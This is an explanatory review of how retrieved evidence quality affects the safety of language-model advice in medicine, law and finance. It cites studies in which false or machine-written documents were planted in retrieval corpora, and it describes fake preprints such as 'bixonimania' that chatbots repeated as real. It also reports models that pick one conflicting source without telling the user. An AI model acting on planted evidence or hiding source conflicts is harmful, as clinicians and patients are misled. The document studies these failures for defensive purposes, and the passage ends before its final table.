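# Evidence Quality and the Safety of Language-Model Advice in Medicine, Law and Finance

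## How retrieved evidence becomes a recommendation

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a computer system fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) then writes an answer from them. Developers use RAG in medicine, law and finance because a closed-book answer, which a model gives from its training alone, can contain invented facts and leaves the reader no document to check. The documents a RAG system can search are called its corpus, and may include clinical guidelines, court decisions, company accounts or web pages of any kind.

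People act on a model's answers, and the safety of those actions depends partly on the documents it retrieves, which can be false, outdated, irrelevant or contradictory. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 studies of such systems in health care. They caution that retrieval does not by itself ensure that the documents are relevant, the answer follows from them, the citations are correct or the advice is clinically safe.

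### From the query to the bedside

Take a doctor treating an adult with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. The patient needs fluid through a vein. The usual choice is a crystalloid, a solution of salts in water. An alternative is hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid whose large molecules, derived from plant starch, help to keep water in the bloodstream. The doctor asks a RAG system whether to give starch. (The medical history below is real. The doctor and the system are an illustration.)

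Errors can start with the query. Suppose the doctor types "is hydroxyethyl starch safe for volume replacement?" without mentioning that the patient has sepsis. The query then matches a large literature on surgery. *Hydroxyethyl starch 130/0.4 for volume replacement therapy in surgical patients* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), for example, pooled randomised trials in adults having operations. Even a good summary of those trials would be about surgical patients rather than patients with sepsis.

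The system then searches the corpus. Some systems match words. Others convert the query and every stored passage into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and retrieve the passages closest to the query. Many do both. All of these methods measure how closely a passage resembles the query, so a fabricated paper about starch in sepsis scores as high as a genuine one. No search method can retrieve a guideline that is missing from the corpus.

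A search may return hundreds of passages, so the system ranks them and keeps a handful. If it ranks them only by similarity to the query, an old trial report can rank above this year's guideline. Several papers from one research group can also fill most of the places, making that group's findings look like agreement among many groups.

The model usually receives passages rather than whole documents. The system may not pass on the page with the date, the retraction notice or the table of harms, and sometimes the harms are missing from the article altogether. *Reporting bias in trials of volume resuscitation with hydroxyethyl starch* (Wiedermann, 2014) describes CRYSTMAS, a trial that compared starch with saline in severe sepsis. After 90 days, 21 patients in the starch group had needed a machine to do the work of their kidneys, compared with 11 in the saline group. The journal article left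 those figures out, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added them to the product's package insert. A corpus of journal articles without drug labels would not contain them.

When the model then writes the answer, it can misstate a passage, add something from its training, cite the wrong source for a claim, or follow one of two contradictory passages without mentioning the other. Researchers seldom test how systems handle conflicting evidence. Zhao and colleagues found such an evaluation in only 9 of the 157 studies they reviewed.

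The doctor still has to decide, and can catch a bad answer only by relying on their own knowledge or checking another source. In *A cross-sectional survey of Chinese anesthesiologists' understanding of fluid resuscitation recommendations*, 68.7% of 1,051 respondents answered in line with the 2021 sepsis guideline, which advises against starch. Nearly a third of these specialists might therefore not have noticed anything wrong with a recommendation to use it.

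In the last step, someone gives the patient a particular fluid in a particular amount. Even sound advice can fail at this step. In the same survey, 39 doctors said they were familiar with the guideline but still did not choose its preferred fluid, and 87.2% of them cited the availability of fluids as a reason.

Most published evaluations cannot show which of these steps a system fails at. A good final score may mean that retrieval worked, or that the model would have answered correctly without it. Zhao and colleagues found that 47 of the 157 studies examined retrieval separately from the final answer, 41 checked whether the answer was faithful to the retrieved text, and 45 used a formal measure of safety. Only 17 studied a system in or near a working clinic.

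### What "evidence quality" combines

Evidence quality here means the extent to which the supplied evidence is relevant, true, current, authoritative and strong enough to support the action at issue. The starch question shows that evidence can have some of these properties and lack others.

The surgical trials are not relevant, whatever their other merits. Evidence can also be false, as were some papers by Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthesiologist who was for years a leading authority on starch. In March 2011 journals retracted 88 of his publications because he had allegedly not obtained ethical approval for the studies, and investigators found that several of his papers were fabricated. A retracted paper may therefore still contain accurate data, but readers no longer have good reason to assume that it does.

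Advice can quote a genuine document correctly and still be out of date. For example, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2026 international guideline for treating sepsis updates its 2021 edition. The 2021 edition made a weak recommendation for albumin, a protein solution, in some patients. The 2026 edition suggests crystalloids alone, with case-by-case exceptions, according to *Hyperoncotic Albumin (20%) Versus Crystalloids for Mortality in Adults with Sepsis*.

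A document's authority is its issuer's standing to settle the question. In June 2013 a committee of the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending every marketing authorisation for starch, and no journal article has the force of such a recommendation. But authority does not guarantee good evidence. Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (2008), in *GRADE*, recall that for a decade medical organisations recommended hormone replacement therapy to women after menopause, largely because they believed it protected the heart. That belief rested on observational studies with inconsistent results. Randomised trials later found no such protection and possibly some added risk.

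That leaves strength. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a widely adopted system for rating it. Reviewers place the evidence for each claimed effect at one of four levels. At "high", further research is very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate; at "very low", any estimate is very uncertain; "moderate" and "low" lie between. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low, and *Core GRADE 4*, part of a restatement of the method published in 2025, keeps those starting points. Reviewers then rate the evidence down for any of five reasons:

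- limitations in how researchers ran the studies
- results that differ from study to study
- indirectness, where the patients, treatments or outcomes are not quite those at issue
- imprecision, where there are too few data to pin the effect down
- reporting bias, where unfavourable results stay unpublished

They can also rate observational evidence up, for example when the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

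Relying on indirect evidence has led to deaths. The FDA licensed two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed irregular heartbeats associated with sudden death. Nobody had shown that the drugs prevented these deaths, and a randomised trial later found that they increased them. Guyatt and colleagues judge that proper attention to the low quality of the original evidence would have saved thousands of lives.

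Under GRADE, guideline panels rate the quality of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. High-quality trials show that long-term warfarin prevents repeat blood clots but causes bleeding. Patients weigh these effects differently, so the recommendation should be weak. Only low-quality evidence links aspirin in children with chickenpox to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness, but a strong recommendation for paracetamol instead is reasonable because it relieves pain about as well. *Precision fluid therapy in sepsis* reports that the 2026 sepsis guideline strongly recommends against starch, based on high-certainty evidence. The guideline's preference for balanced crystalloids (whose salts are closer to those of blood) over saline is conditional, based on moderate-certainty evidence, and has an exception for traumatic brain injury. Panels use "recommend" for strong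 recommendations and "suggest" for weak or conditional ones. A model changes the advice if its summary replaces "suggest" with "recommend" or omits the exception.

Lawyers use a different scale, which separates binding from persuasive authority. Binding authority is law that a court must follow, such as a statute in force or the decision of a higher court in the same jurisdiction. Persuasive authority is anything a court may consider and reject, such as a ruling from elsewhere or a scholarly treatise. Federal trial judges in California must follow a decision of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, but those in New York may reject it. Even in a binding case, courts must follow only the reasoning needed for the result and may disregard passing remarks. Unlike a GRADE rating, a precedent's binding force doesn't depend on its quality, so a lower court must follow even a poorly reasoned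 precedent until someone with the power to overrule it does so.

In finance, sources range in reliability roughly from audited filings to promotional pages. A listed company's annual accounts include an independent auditor's opinion, and the company and its officers can be held liable for material misstatements. The audit covers only the financial statements for a past period, so it gives no assurance about a forecast elsewhere in the same filing. A page promoting a fund or savings product may contain nothing false but still omit the fees or show only the years in which the product did well.

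### Grounded and still unsafe

An answer is grounded if the sources it cites support its claims. Checking for this catches invented claims and wrong citations, but it cannot catch errors in the sources.

Suppose the doctor's system retrieves one of Boldt's retracted reports, from a copy without the retraction notice, and the passage states that patients given starch survived as often as patients given other fluids. The model summarises the passage faithfully, cites it and recommends starch. An evaluator scoring faithfulness would give the answer full marks, because the citation leads to a real paper and each claim matches a sentence in it. But the Scandinavian 6S trial, one of the large starch trials summarised in *Starch Wars*, followed 798 patients with sepsis and found that starch was the more dangerous fluid, with more kidney failure needing treatment and more deaths by 90 days.

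Removing the retracted papers from the corpus would not fully fix this. Wiedermann reports that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, at first showed no overall effect of starch on survival. When researchers left out seven studies by Boldt's group, mortality was significantly higher among patients given starch. A meta-analysis by other authors that includes the bad studies reproduces their error and may have no retraction notice of its own.

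### The action threshold

A bad document can cause harm only if it changes what someone does. *Rational decision making in medicine* notes that evidence varies by degree, while a decision is either to act or not to act. The link between them is the action threshold, the probability above which acting has a better expected result than not acting.

The derivation is short. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the classic version, due to Pauker and Kassirer. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Treating a patient who has it gains B, compared with leaving that patient untreated. Treating a patient who does not have it costs C (they write H, for harm). The expected net gain from treating is then

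p × B − (1 − p) × C

Treatment is worthwhile when this is at least zero, and rearranging gives

p ≥ C / (B + C)

With B = 9 and C = 1, the threshold is 0.10, which would suit a mild treatment for a dangerous disease. With B = 1 and C = 9, it rises to 0.90. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives malaria as a case where doctors may treat at a low probability, and chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung as one where they want near certainty.

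In one patient, a bad source raises p from 0.05, the value the sound evidence supports, to 0.15. The doctor therefore treats the patient, which is a mistake because the expected net gain at 0.05 is 0.45 − 0.95, a loss of 0.50. In a second patient, the source raises p from 0.40 to 0.80. This error is four times as large, but the doctor correctly treats at either value. Someone grading the system on the accuracy of its probabilities would rate the second case far worse, though only the first led to a wrong action.

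A source can cause harm without changing the estimate of p. The distorted literature on starch understated C by making the fluid look less harmful than it was. If the true values are B = 1 and C = 9, but the documents make C look like 1, the apparent threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.50. A doctor who correctly estimates this patient's chance of benefit at 0.60 then goes ahead, even though the expected result is a loss.

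The formula assumes that no further test is available and that p and the outcomes are independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the second assumption fails when the "disease" is the event that treatment should prevent, such as another blood clot in someone who has already had one, because the event is then counted in both the probability and the outcome. Their rule for those cases is to treat when the risk of the event without treatment exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events that treatment prevents. If a drug seriously harms 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, the threshold is 2.5% for a patient who minds the harm and the clot equally, and 5% for one who minds the harm twice as much.

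Tests of real models show the gap between accuracy and safety. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, on written patient cases. The service had sent only about 48% of emergencies to the emergency department, along with about 10% of non-emergencies. The reanalysis asked several models, including the one reported to underlie the service, for the probability that each patient needed emergency care. The models ranked the patients well, giving a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95 to 99% of the time.

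The main set had 64 emergencies and 512 other cases, so at the reported rates the service was right in about 85% of cases. The other models caught between 94% and 100% of emergencies and made needless referrals in between 12% and 28% of other cases. A hypothetical system with the worst rate in each range would be right only about 74% of the time. But if a needless referral counts as one unit of harm and a missed emergency as ten, that system does less than half as much harm as the service, about 182 units compared with about 384.

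Yamin and colleagues attribute much of the service's shortfall to its threshold for referral. When they told the underlying model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as a needless referral, it caught about 50% more emergencies with no increase in needless referrals. Some of the gap remains unexplained, because the service did worse than the model's probabilities would predict and the version originally tested is no longer available.

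They also found that most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning that stated confidence did not match how often the models were right. A hospital can partly compensate by using its own reviewed cases to set the threshold, as long as the ranking of patients stays informative and stable. However, the experiment used case descriptions without retrieved documents. A false document can raise p for one patient and not for the next, so no single threshold can correct for it. A system can decline to answer when its evidence looks inadequate, but it first has to detect the problem.

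## Medical questions with contradictory documents

A search of ordinary medical sources can return documents that support opposite answers, which is one sign that some of the evidence may be unsound. How a system should respond depends on why the documents conflict, which is often unclear from the documents themselves.

### Errors and real disagreements

Two retrieved documents may conflict because one is wrong, such as a web page claiming that vaping is harmless, which a good answer would reject. But official sources also contradict each other. *ARCagent* (2026) describes a question-answering system for ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis, also called chronic fatigue syndrome), a disease on which authoritative guidelines conflict. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) attributes such conflicts mainly to organisational fragmentation.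 When separate bodies write guidelines for separate diseases, a patient with two diseases can receive incompatible advice, though each guideline may be sound for the patients it was written for. Other conflicts are only apparent, like the one between trials of starch in surgery and in sepsis.

A document can also conflict with what the model learned in training. Either may be right, since training data go out of date and documents can be false. In tests, models tend to follow the document. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took questions about real clinical trials and replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, a household object or a poison. Nine models mostly answered as if the altered trials were genuine. Even when told to be sceptical, each model answered "uncertain" on average less than 13 percentage points more often for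 the altered trials than for the originals. The questions asked what "these studies" showed, so the task partly required following the studies, but a doctor would still have questioned a trial of a toxic dose of cocaine.

Developers who instruct a system to trust its documents, so that it doesn't invent facts, can unintentionally make it more likely to repeat errors in those documents. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen systems documents containing planted wrong answers, mostly to general-knowledge questions. They counted only questions that a system had answered correctly without documents. One prompt made the documents the primary source of truth even if they looked mistaken, and another let the system rely on its training instead. Systems adopted the planted answer 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points more often under the first prompt, depending on the set of questions.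 On one of those sets, accuracy with unaltered documents was about the same under both prompts.

When older and newer findings conflict, neither is necessarily a mistake. The older one may have been the best reading of the evidence at the time. If the body that issued a guideline has formally replaced it, the new version takes precedence. But a newer trial doesn't automatically take precedence over one published ten years earlier, because the older trial may be larger and better run.

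### Reversing the order of two documents

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) measured how conflicting documents affect models' answers and confidence. It tested six open-weight models (models anyone can download and run), all small by current standards: Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama adapted for medicine.

The questions came from a test set that Zhang, Bornet and colleagues built for *HealthContradict* (2025). Each of its 920 items has a yes-or-no health question and two web pages, one supporting the answer that scientific evidence favours and one opposing it. The pages average 2,347 words. Han and colleagues asked each model every question under five conditions and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". The larger probability is the model's confidence. The table shows averages over the six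 models.

| Documents supplied | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 0.057 |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% | 0.456 |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% | 0.084 |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% | 0.168 |

The researchers calculated the calibration error by sorting answers into ten bands by confidence. They took the gap between average confidence and the proportion of correct answers in each band, then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. A perfect score is zero. With only the incorrect page, the calibration error was about 46 points, eight times the error with only the correct page.

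When models were given both pages with the correct one first, they were as accurate as they were with no documents. Putting the incorrect page first lowered accuracy by 11 points. The right answer is "no" for 73.5% of the items, so a program that always answered "no" would have been more accurate than the average model when the incorrect page came first.

All six models did worse when the incorrect page came first. The difference ranged from 2.1 points for Qwen3.5-9B, which could be due to chance, to 19.3 points for Phi-4. Reversing the order of the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of a model's answers. The models' confidence was a poor indicator of which answers would change. For example, when asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" with the correct page first and "no" with the incorrect page first, with a confidence of about 1.00 both times.

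That example also shows a weakness in the test set. The page counted as correct said that exercise raises HDL cholesterol (the protective kind) and lowers triglycerides, another fat in the blood. The page counted as incorrect said that exercise does not directly lower cholesterol. A careful reader could accept both, so some of the "wrong" answers may be reasonable readings of a vague question.

The advantage of coming first is also less consistent than the results for these six models suggest. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 94.5% with the correct page first and 81.1% with it last. But a model with one billion parameters did 5.9 points better with the correct page last. They found almost no difference for Meditron3-8B, whereas Han and colleagues found a difference of 7.2 points for the same model on the same items. Details such as how the software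 formats the prompt may explain the discrepancy between the two studies. A developer would have to test both orders on the system in use to know whether putting the best source first helps.

### A score for deciding when to abstain

To abstain when it should, a system needs a signal that its answer is likely to be wrong. Confidence did not provide a useful signal when the model was given only the incorrect page. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 47.7% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

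Han and colleagues therefore combined confidence with a second signal. Their conflict-aware abstention score for a question x is

s(x) = (1 − α) × c(x) − α × r(x)

Here c(x) is the language model's confidence, and r(x) estimates the probability that the answer is confidently wrong (wrong with confidence above 0.7). The weight α balances the two. At α = 0 the score is just confidence, and the main experiments used α = 0.5. A separate statistical model, the detector, produces r(x). The researchers trained it on the language model's confidence signals and on numerical summaries of the question and documents. The system ranks its answers by score, gives the highest-ranked ones and withholds the rest.

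Suppose one answer has a confidence of 0.95 and a risk estimate of 0.80. Its score is 0.475 − 0.400 = 0.075. Another has a confidence of 0.75 and a risk estimate of 0.10, so it scores 0.375 − 0.050 = 0.325. Ranking by confidence alone would send the first answer to the user before the second, but the combined score reverses that order.

The next table gives the accuracy of the system's answers when it aimed to answer three-quarters, half or a quarter of the questions. The researchers trained the detector on 80% of the items and tested it on the other 20%.

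| Target share answered | Incorrect page only: confidence | Incorrect page only: combined score | Incorrect page first: confidence | Incorrect page first: combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40.1% | 47.2% | 75.9% | 79.6% |
| 50% | 40.4% | 60.8% | 77.6% | 88.0% |
| 25% | 39.2% | 72.6% | 79.7% | 94.1% |

The comparison is not quite even because some models gave so many answers the same near-maximal confidence that no cut-off could separate them. At the 25% target, the confidence method answered about 40% of questions, while the combined score answered 22% to 25%. The combined score's advantage holds where the shares match. Llama-3.1-8B, given only the incorrect page, answered about a quarter of questions under either method and got 63.6% right with the combined score, compared with 30.4% with confidence.

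A bigger problem is that the researchers trained a separate detector for each condition, so the one for "incorrect page only" had seen only cases with a false document. A hospital has no way of knowing that its system is in that condition. The researchers also tried a detector trained on drops in confidence relative to the correct-page condition. It did no better than raw confidence when the incorrect page was alone, and worse when the incorrect page came first.

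The 920 items also contain only 81 distinct questions. An ordinary random split would put many of the same questions in both the training and test sets, so the detector could partly memorise which questions go wrong. The score is promising, but nobody has shown that the detector works on new questions with documents of unknown quality. Even under the favourable test conditions, more than a quarter of the "safest" answers were wrong when only the incorrect page was supplied.

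### Abstracts from five decades

Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, studied conflicts between older and newer findings. They started with patient leaflets from Australia's medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration. For each of 1,476 medicines, they turned the leaflet's headings into six questions, such as how to use the medicine and what its side effects are. This produced 8,856 questions, each with the leaflet's text as the reference answer.

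They then searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. To avoid filling the sample from one period, they grouped the results by year and took the most-cited abstract from each year in turn, up to 20 per question. When the results covered too many years, they sampled years about three apart.

To detect contradictions, the researchers split the abstracts into sentences and paired sentences from different abstracts that were similar in meaning. A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) estimated the probability that the sentences in each pair contradicted each other. The contradiction score for two abstracts was the highest probability among their sentence pairs. The method doesn't check whether the studies are comparable, so it could flag a contradiction between a study in which a drug worked in adults and one in which it failed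 in children.

Five models answered questions using five abstracts at a time. The researchers chose abstracts that most closely matched the question, most contradicted the rest, or least contradicted the rest. One measure of answer quality was word overlap with the leaflet, scored from 0 to 1. Averaged over the models, the score was 0.131 for the closest matches and 0.114 for the most contradictory abstracts.

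The paper reports this as a fall of 18.2%, but its printed scores give about 13%. Contradiction may explain only a small part of the fall. The average was 0.118 with the least contradictory abstracts, so roughly three-quarters of the fall occurred even with those. The more likely cause is that both sets of abstracts matched the question less well.

Shared wording is also a poor measure of safety, because an answer can reproduce most of a leaflet and get the dose wrong. Javadi and colleagues did not compare answers from old abstracts with answers from new ones, so they did not measure how much an outdated abstract damages an answer. Their ranking of "closest matches" also gave extra weight to recent papers, which mixes age with relevance. They found that high contradiction scores were more common among abstracts published since the early 2000s, and they attribute this to the growth of research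 and the overturning of earlier consensus.

### Choosing a side without disclosing it

A model given two contradictory documents may follow one without telling the reader that the other exists. *Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) measured how often this happens in very small models, chiefly Qwen3.5-0.8B. Each question was about a general fact and came with two documents that gave incompatible answers, such as 1996 and 1989 for the first Pokémon game. In a baseline run, 10.9% of 1,443 answers acknowledged the conflict. With an explicit instruction to describe any disagreement, the model did so in 35.3% of 1,500 answers. About two-thirds of those left the question open, and the rest still leaned towards one document.

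The instruction roughly tripled disclosure but still failed most of the time. Assefa and Cho then examined the model's internal calculations and found a pattern in the middle layers that indicated, almost without error, which document the answer was following. A different pattern, in a later layer, was linked to disclosure. They adjusted the calculations toward disclosure on 109 questions that the model could not answer without documents and on which the instruction had failed. The model then acknowledged the conflict in 46 of them. Choosing a source and disclosing the choice therefore seem to be partly separate processes, at least in a model this small.

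Larger models also leave conflicts out of their answers. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They wrote false documents about facts in health, psychology and economics that every model got right at least 80% of the time without documents, so each document conflicted with the model's training. In a multiple-choice test that also used questions from two earlier test sets, only about a third of the answers flagged the conflict. Models that flagged it were much more likely to keep the correct answer. Gemini and the two open-weight models, Qwen and DeepSeek, mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their answers, and many chat products hide the reasoning by default.

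The researchers also tested whether higher stakes changed how models responded. One false document recommended treating a stab wound to the chest by draining the space around the lung, when the patient needed blood drained from around the heart. The low-stakes request was for help with personal study notes, and the high-stakes one was for help updating an emergency department's protocol. Across all such requests, models flagged conflicts about equally often at both levels. Only Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 became less willing to carry out the task when the stakes were high.

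The plausibility of the false claim mattered far more. Models flagged nearly every conflict when the claim was scientifically impossible, but only about a quarter when it looked fully plausible. The models rated plausibility themselves, so the exact figures need checking against experts' judgement. If the pattern holds, models warn least often about the errors that readers are least likely to notice.

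*ARCagent* uses a registry to identify conflicts between sources instead of relying on the model to detect them. The registry lists which sources disagree and on which claims, and the system consults it when ranking and presenting evidence. The registry can cover only conflicts that somebody has already identified.

### Two doses for one patient

Suppose a doctor asks a RAG system how much enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, to give an 80 kg patient with a clot in a leg vein. One retrieved passage gives 1 mg per kg every 12 hours, which is 160 mg a day. Another gives 1 mg per kg once a day, which is 80 mg. Both doses are on the drug's US label, but the lower one is for patients with severe kidney impairment, who clear the drug slowly. The system retrieved that passage without the condition, and the doctor's question did not mention kidneys.

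Suppose there is a 20% chance that the patient has severe impairment. Suppose also that the higher dose does 10 units of harm to a patient with impairment, through bleeding, and the lower dose does 4 units to a patient without it, because the clot may grow. A dose halfway between does half of each harm. The time and effort of checking kidney function first count as 0.5 units of harm.

| Response | Expected harm |
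|---|---|
| Choose 160 mg a day | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 |
| Choose 80 mg a day | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 |
| Average the two, 120 mg a day | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6 |
| Defer until someone checks kidney function | 0.5 |

Choosing one dose is defensible when other information settles the question. On these numbers, giving 160 mg is better than checking only if the chance of severe impairment is below 5%, which a recent normal kidney test could establish. The relative authority of the sources can also settle the question. *ClinicBot* (2026) presents a system that organises evidence by grade, on the grounds that most medical RAG systems wrongly treat all retrieved evidence equally. Ranking would not help with the two enoxaparin passages, which have the same source, but it would help with a corrupted dose. ClashEval, an earlier test that Zhang and colleagues describe, used drug reference pages with altered doses,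 which no fact about the patient could reconcile with the originals. In such cases, the answer should follow the official label and give that as the reason for its choice.

Averaging the two doses produces one that neither passage supports and that is wrong for both groups of patients. If harm grows in proportion to the error, the average's expected harm falls between those of the two doses, so it is never the best option. The average could be better than both if large errors were disproportionately harmful, though checking would probably still be better here. Averaging makes sense for repeated estimates of one quantity, as in a meta-analysis that gives more precise trials more weight.

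Reporting the disagreement is defensible when the reader can resolve it. Both passages begin with the same 80 mg injection and differ only on whether to repeat it after 12 hours. An answer that explained this and named kidney function as the deciding fact would let the doctor start treatment and order the test. A patient at home could do little with the same answer. Reporting is also right for real scientific disagreement, such as when two sound guidelines weigh a treatment's benefits and harms differently. There is then no error to remove, and the patient's preferences may decide which guideline to follow.

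Deferring to a pharmacist or doctor is best when a mistake would do more harm than the wait, whoever is legally responsible for the outcome. Here the wait does little harm, because the first injection is the same either way and leaves 12 hours for the test. If the nearest laboratory were far away and getting a result caused 3 units of harm, the 160 mg dose would be better, at 2.0 units.

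## Fabricated claims and retracted studies in medical answers

Both enoxaparin passages were genuine, but some other recommendations are invented or rest on a retracted study. Such evidence can look exactly like sound evidence, and a search may return nothing that contradicts it.

### False advice in discharge notes

In February 2026 *The Lancet Digital Health* published a large test of how models handle false medical claims. Mahmud Omar, a researcher at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, and colleagues sent more than 3.4 million prompts to 20 models, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*. The hospital's own press release, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives nine models and over a million prompts, but a Lancet commentary excerpted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* has the larger figures. The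 false claims came from three sets of material:

- 140 pieces of misinformation that physicians chose from more than 760 posts on two public forums
- real hospital discharge notes, into each of which two physicians inserted one false recommendation
- 300 short invented cases, or vignettes, which physicians checked for realism

The researchers asked each model whether a text contained incorrect or fabricated information, and counted how often it accepted the false claim. HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports that models accepted it in 50,108 of 158,000 neutrally worded prompts, or 31.7%. The rate was 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for forum posts, so the overall rate depends heavily on how many prompts came from each source.

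Press accounts give the 9% and 46% figures correctly, but some misdescribe the comparison. The forum posts and discharge notes contained different claims. Advice to insert garlic rectally for immune support came from a forum, while a discharge note recommended cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. Yet Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* says that models failed 46% of the time when researchers rewrote the "exact same claim" in clinical language.

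The difference in claims could explain much of the gap. Forum rumours and their refutations both circulate widely, and models may have learned both in training. Some of the errors in the notes were subtler, such as telling patients to avoid citrus fruit before a blood test or to dissolve a laxative in hot water to activate it. The vignettes are also evidence against a simple explanation based on style, because models seldom accepted the false claims in them even though the researchers had designed the cases to be clinically realistic.

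In another part of the experiment, the researchers did keep the claims the same, repeating each one with ten kinds of faulty argument, such as an appeal to popularity. Science-Based Medicine reports that acceptance rose from 32% to 35% when the prompt included a senior clinician's endorsement of the claim, and to 34% when it included a warning of serious consequences for ignoring the claim. Live Science reports that the appeal to authority made models more sceptical, but the other accounts contradict this. The appeal to popularity lowered acceptance to 11.9%.

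An explicit appeal to authority thus added about 3 percentage points, while the gap between notes and forum posts was 37 points. The 3 points may not be due to authority alone. In the examples that Science-Based Medicine quotes, the neutral prompt asks whether a recommendation contains anything incorrect, while the authority prompt asks whether it is correct. A model that tends to answer "yes" would therefore endorse more incorrect recommendations under the second wording.

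Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, concludes in the Mount Sinai release that "what matters is less whether a claim is correct than how it is written". The experiment does not establish this. Clinical prose could plausibly make a claim seem more authoritative, but measuring its effect would require writing each claim both as a forum post and as a discharge instruction.

The result for discharge notes is worrying whatever its cause, because the models had instructions to look for errors. A system that summarises notes in a hospital may have no such instruction.

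Results also varied widely between models. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B-it accepted 63.6%. Models trained further on medical text generally did worse than general-purpose ones. One of them, MediPhi, accepted 0% because it refused to answer almost everything. The models named in these accounts date from 2024 and 2025, so their exact rates are a poor guide to current products.

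### Invented tests and an invented disease

HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* describes an earlier experiment by the Mount Sinai group, published in August 2025, that tested six chatbots with 300 medical queries. Each query contained one made-up detail, such as a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" or a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". The chatbots elaborated on the made-up detail between 50% and 82% of the time.

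The researchers then added a one-sentence warning to the start of the prompt, saying that the information might be inaccurate. ScienceBlog's *AI Chatbots Often Spread Medical Falsehoods, Study Finds* (2025) reports that this cut the errors nearly in half. If every model had improved by that proportion, even the best would still have accepted the fabrication in more than a quarter of its answers.

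These rates count all elaborations equally, though an invented treatment can do more harm than an invented reference. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) tests five models on 100 orthodontics questions, 45 of which name something that does not exist, and sorts the errors by what a clinician acting on them would do.

Retrieval can help a system detect an invented term only until somebody publishes a page about it. Before then, a search for a non-existent blood test should find nothing, and the system could treat the empty result as a warning.

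Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, ran that experiment with "bixonimania". Her team invented the condition, gave it symptoms such as sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids, and attributed it to computer screens. Chris Stokel-Walker reported the results in *Nature* in April 2026. According to an excerpt of his article on Library Learning Space, the team uploaded two fake studies in early 2024 to a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review. The studies appeared under a fictional author's name. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* says that the papers mentioned "Starfleet Academy" in their acknowledgements and stated outright that the research was made up.

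Within weeks, major chatbots were describing the disease as real. Gadget Review reports that Microsoft Copilot called it a "rare condition" on 13 April 2024, Google's Gemini linked it to blue light and Perplexity gave figures for how common it was. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, ChatGPT could suggest the disease to someone who had only described the symptoms. Such a user would have had no reason to suspect that the disease was made up.

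The speed suggests that at least some of the chatbots found the material through web search, since developers usually need months to gather text, train a model and release it. Few pages contain a made-up word, so fake ones can easily come first in a search for it. Any particular answer may still have come from another page about the condition rather than from the preprints themselves. The answers to people who gave only symptoms are harder to explain, because many genuine pages describe sore eyes.

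Other researchers then cited the fake studies in peer-reviewed literature. Tangermann notes in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that both preprints have since been taken down. Their removal does not correct the papers that cited them, so a system that searched only peer-reviewed journals could still retrieve the name of the disease.

### One harmful page, or several

For most health questions, a search can find both correct and false pages. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, measured how much the correct pages help. They used 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other treatments, with web pages that human assessors had already labelled helpful or harmful. They added machine-written documents designed to look credible while supporting the wrong answer.

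The next table shows how often each model's answer agreed with the medical evidence on the 27 general questions, when the user asked in neutral terms and the model received at most one document. The last column shows the results for the most damaging type of machine-written document.

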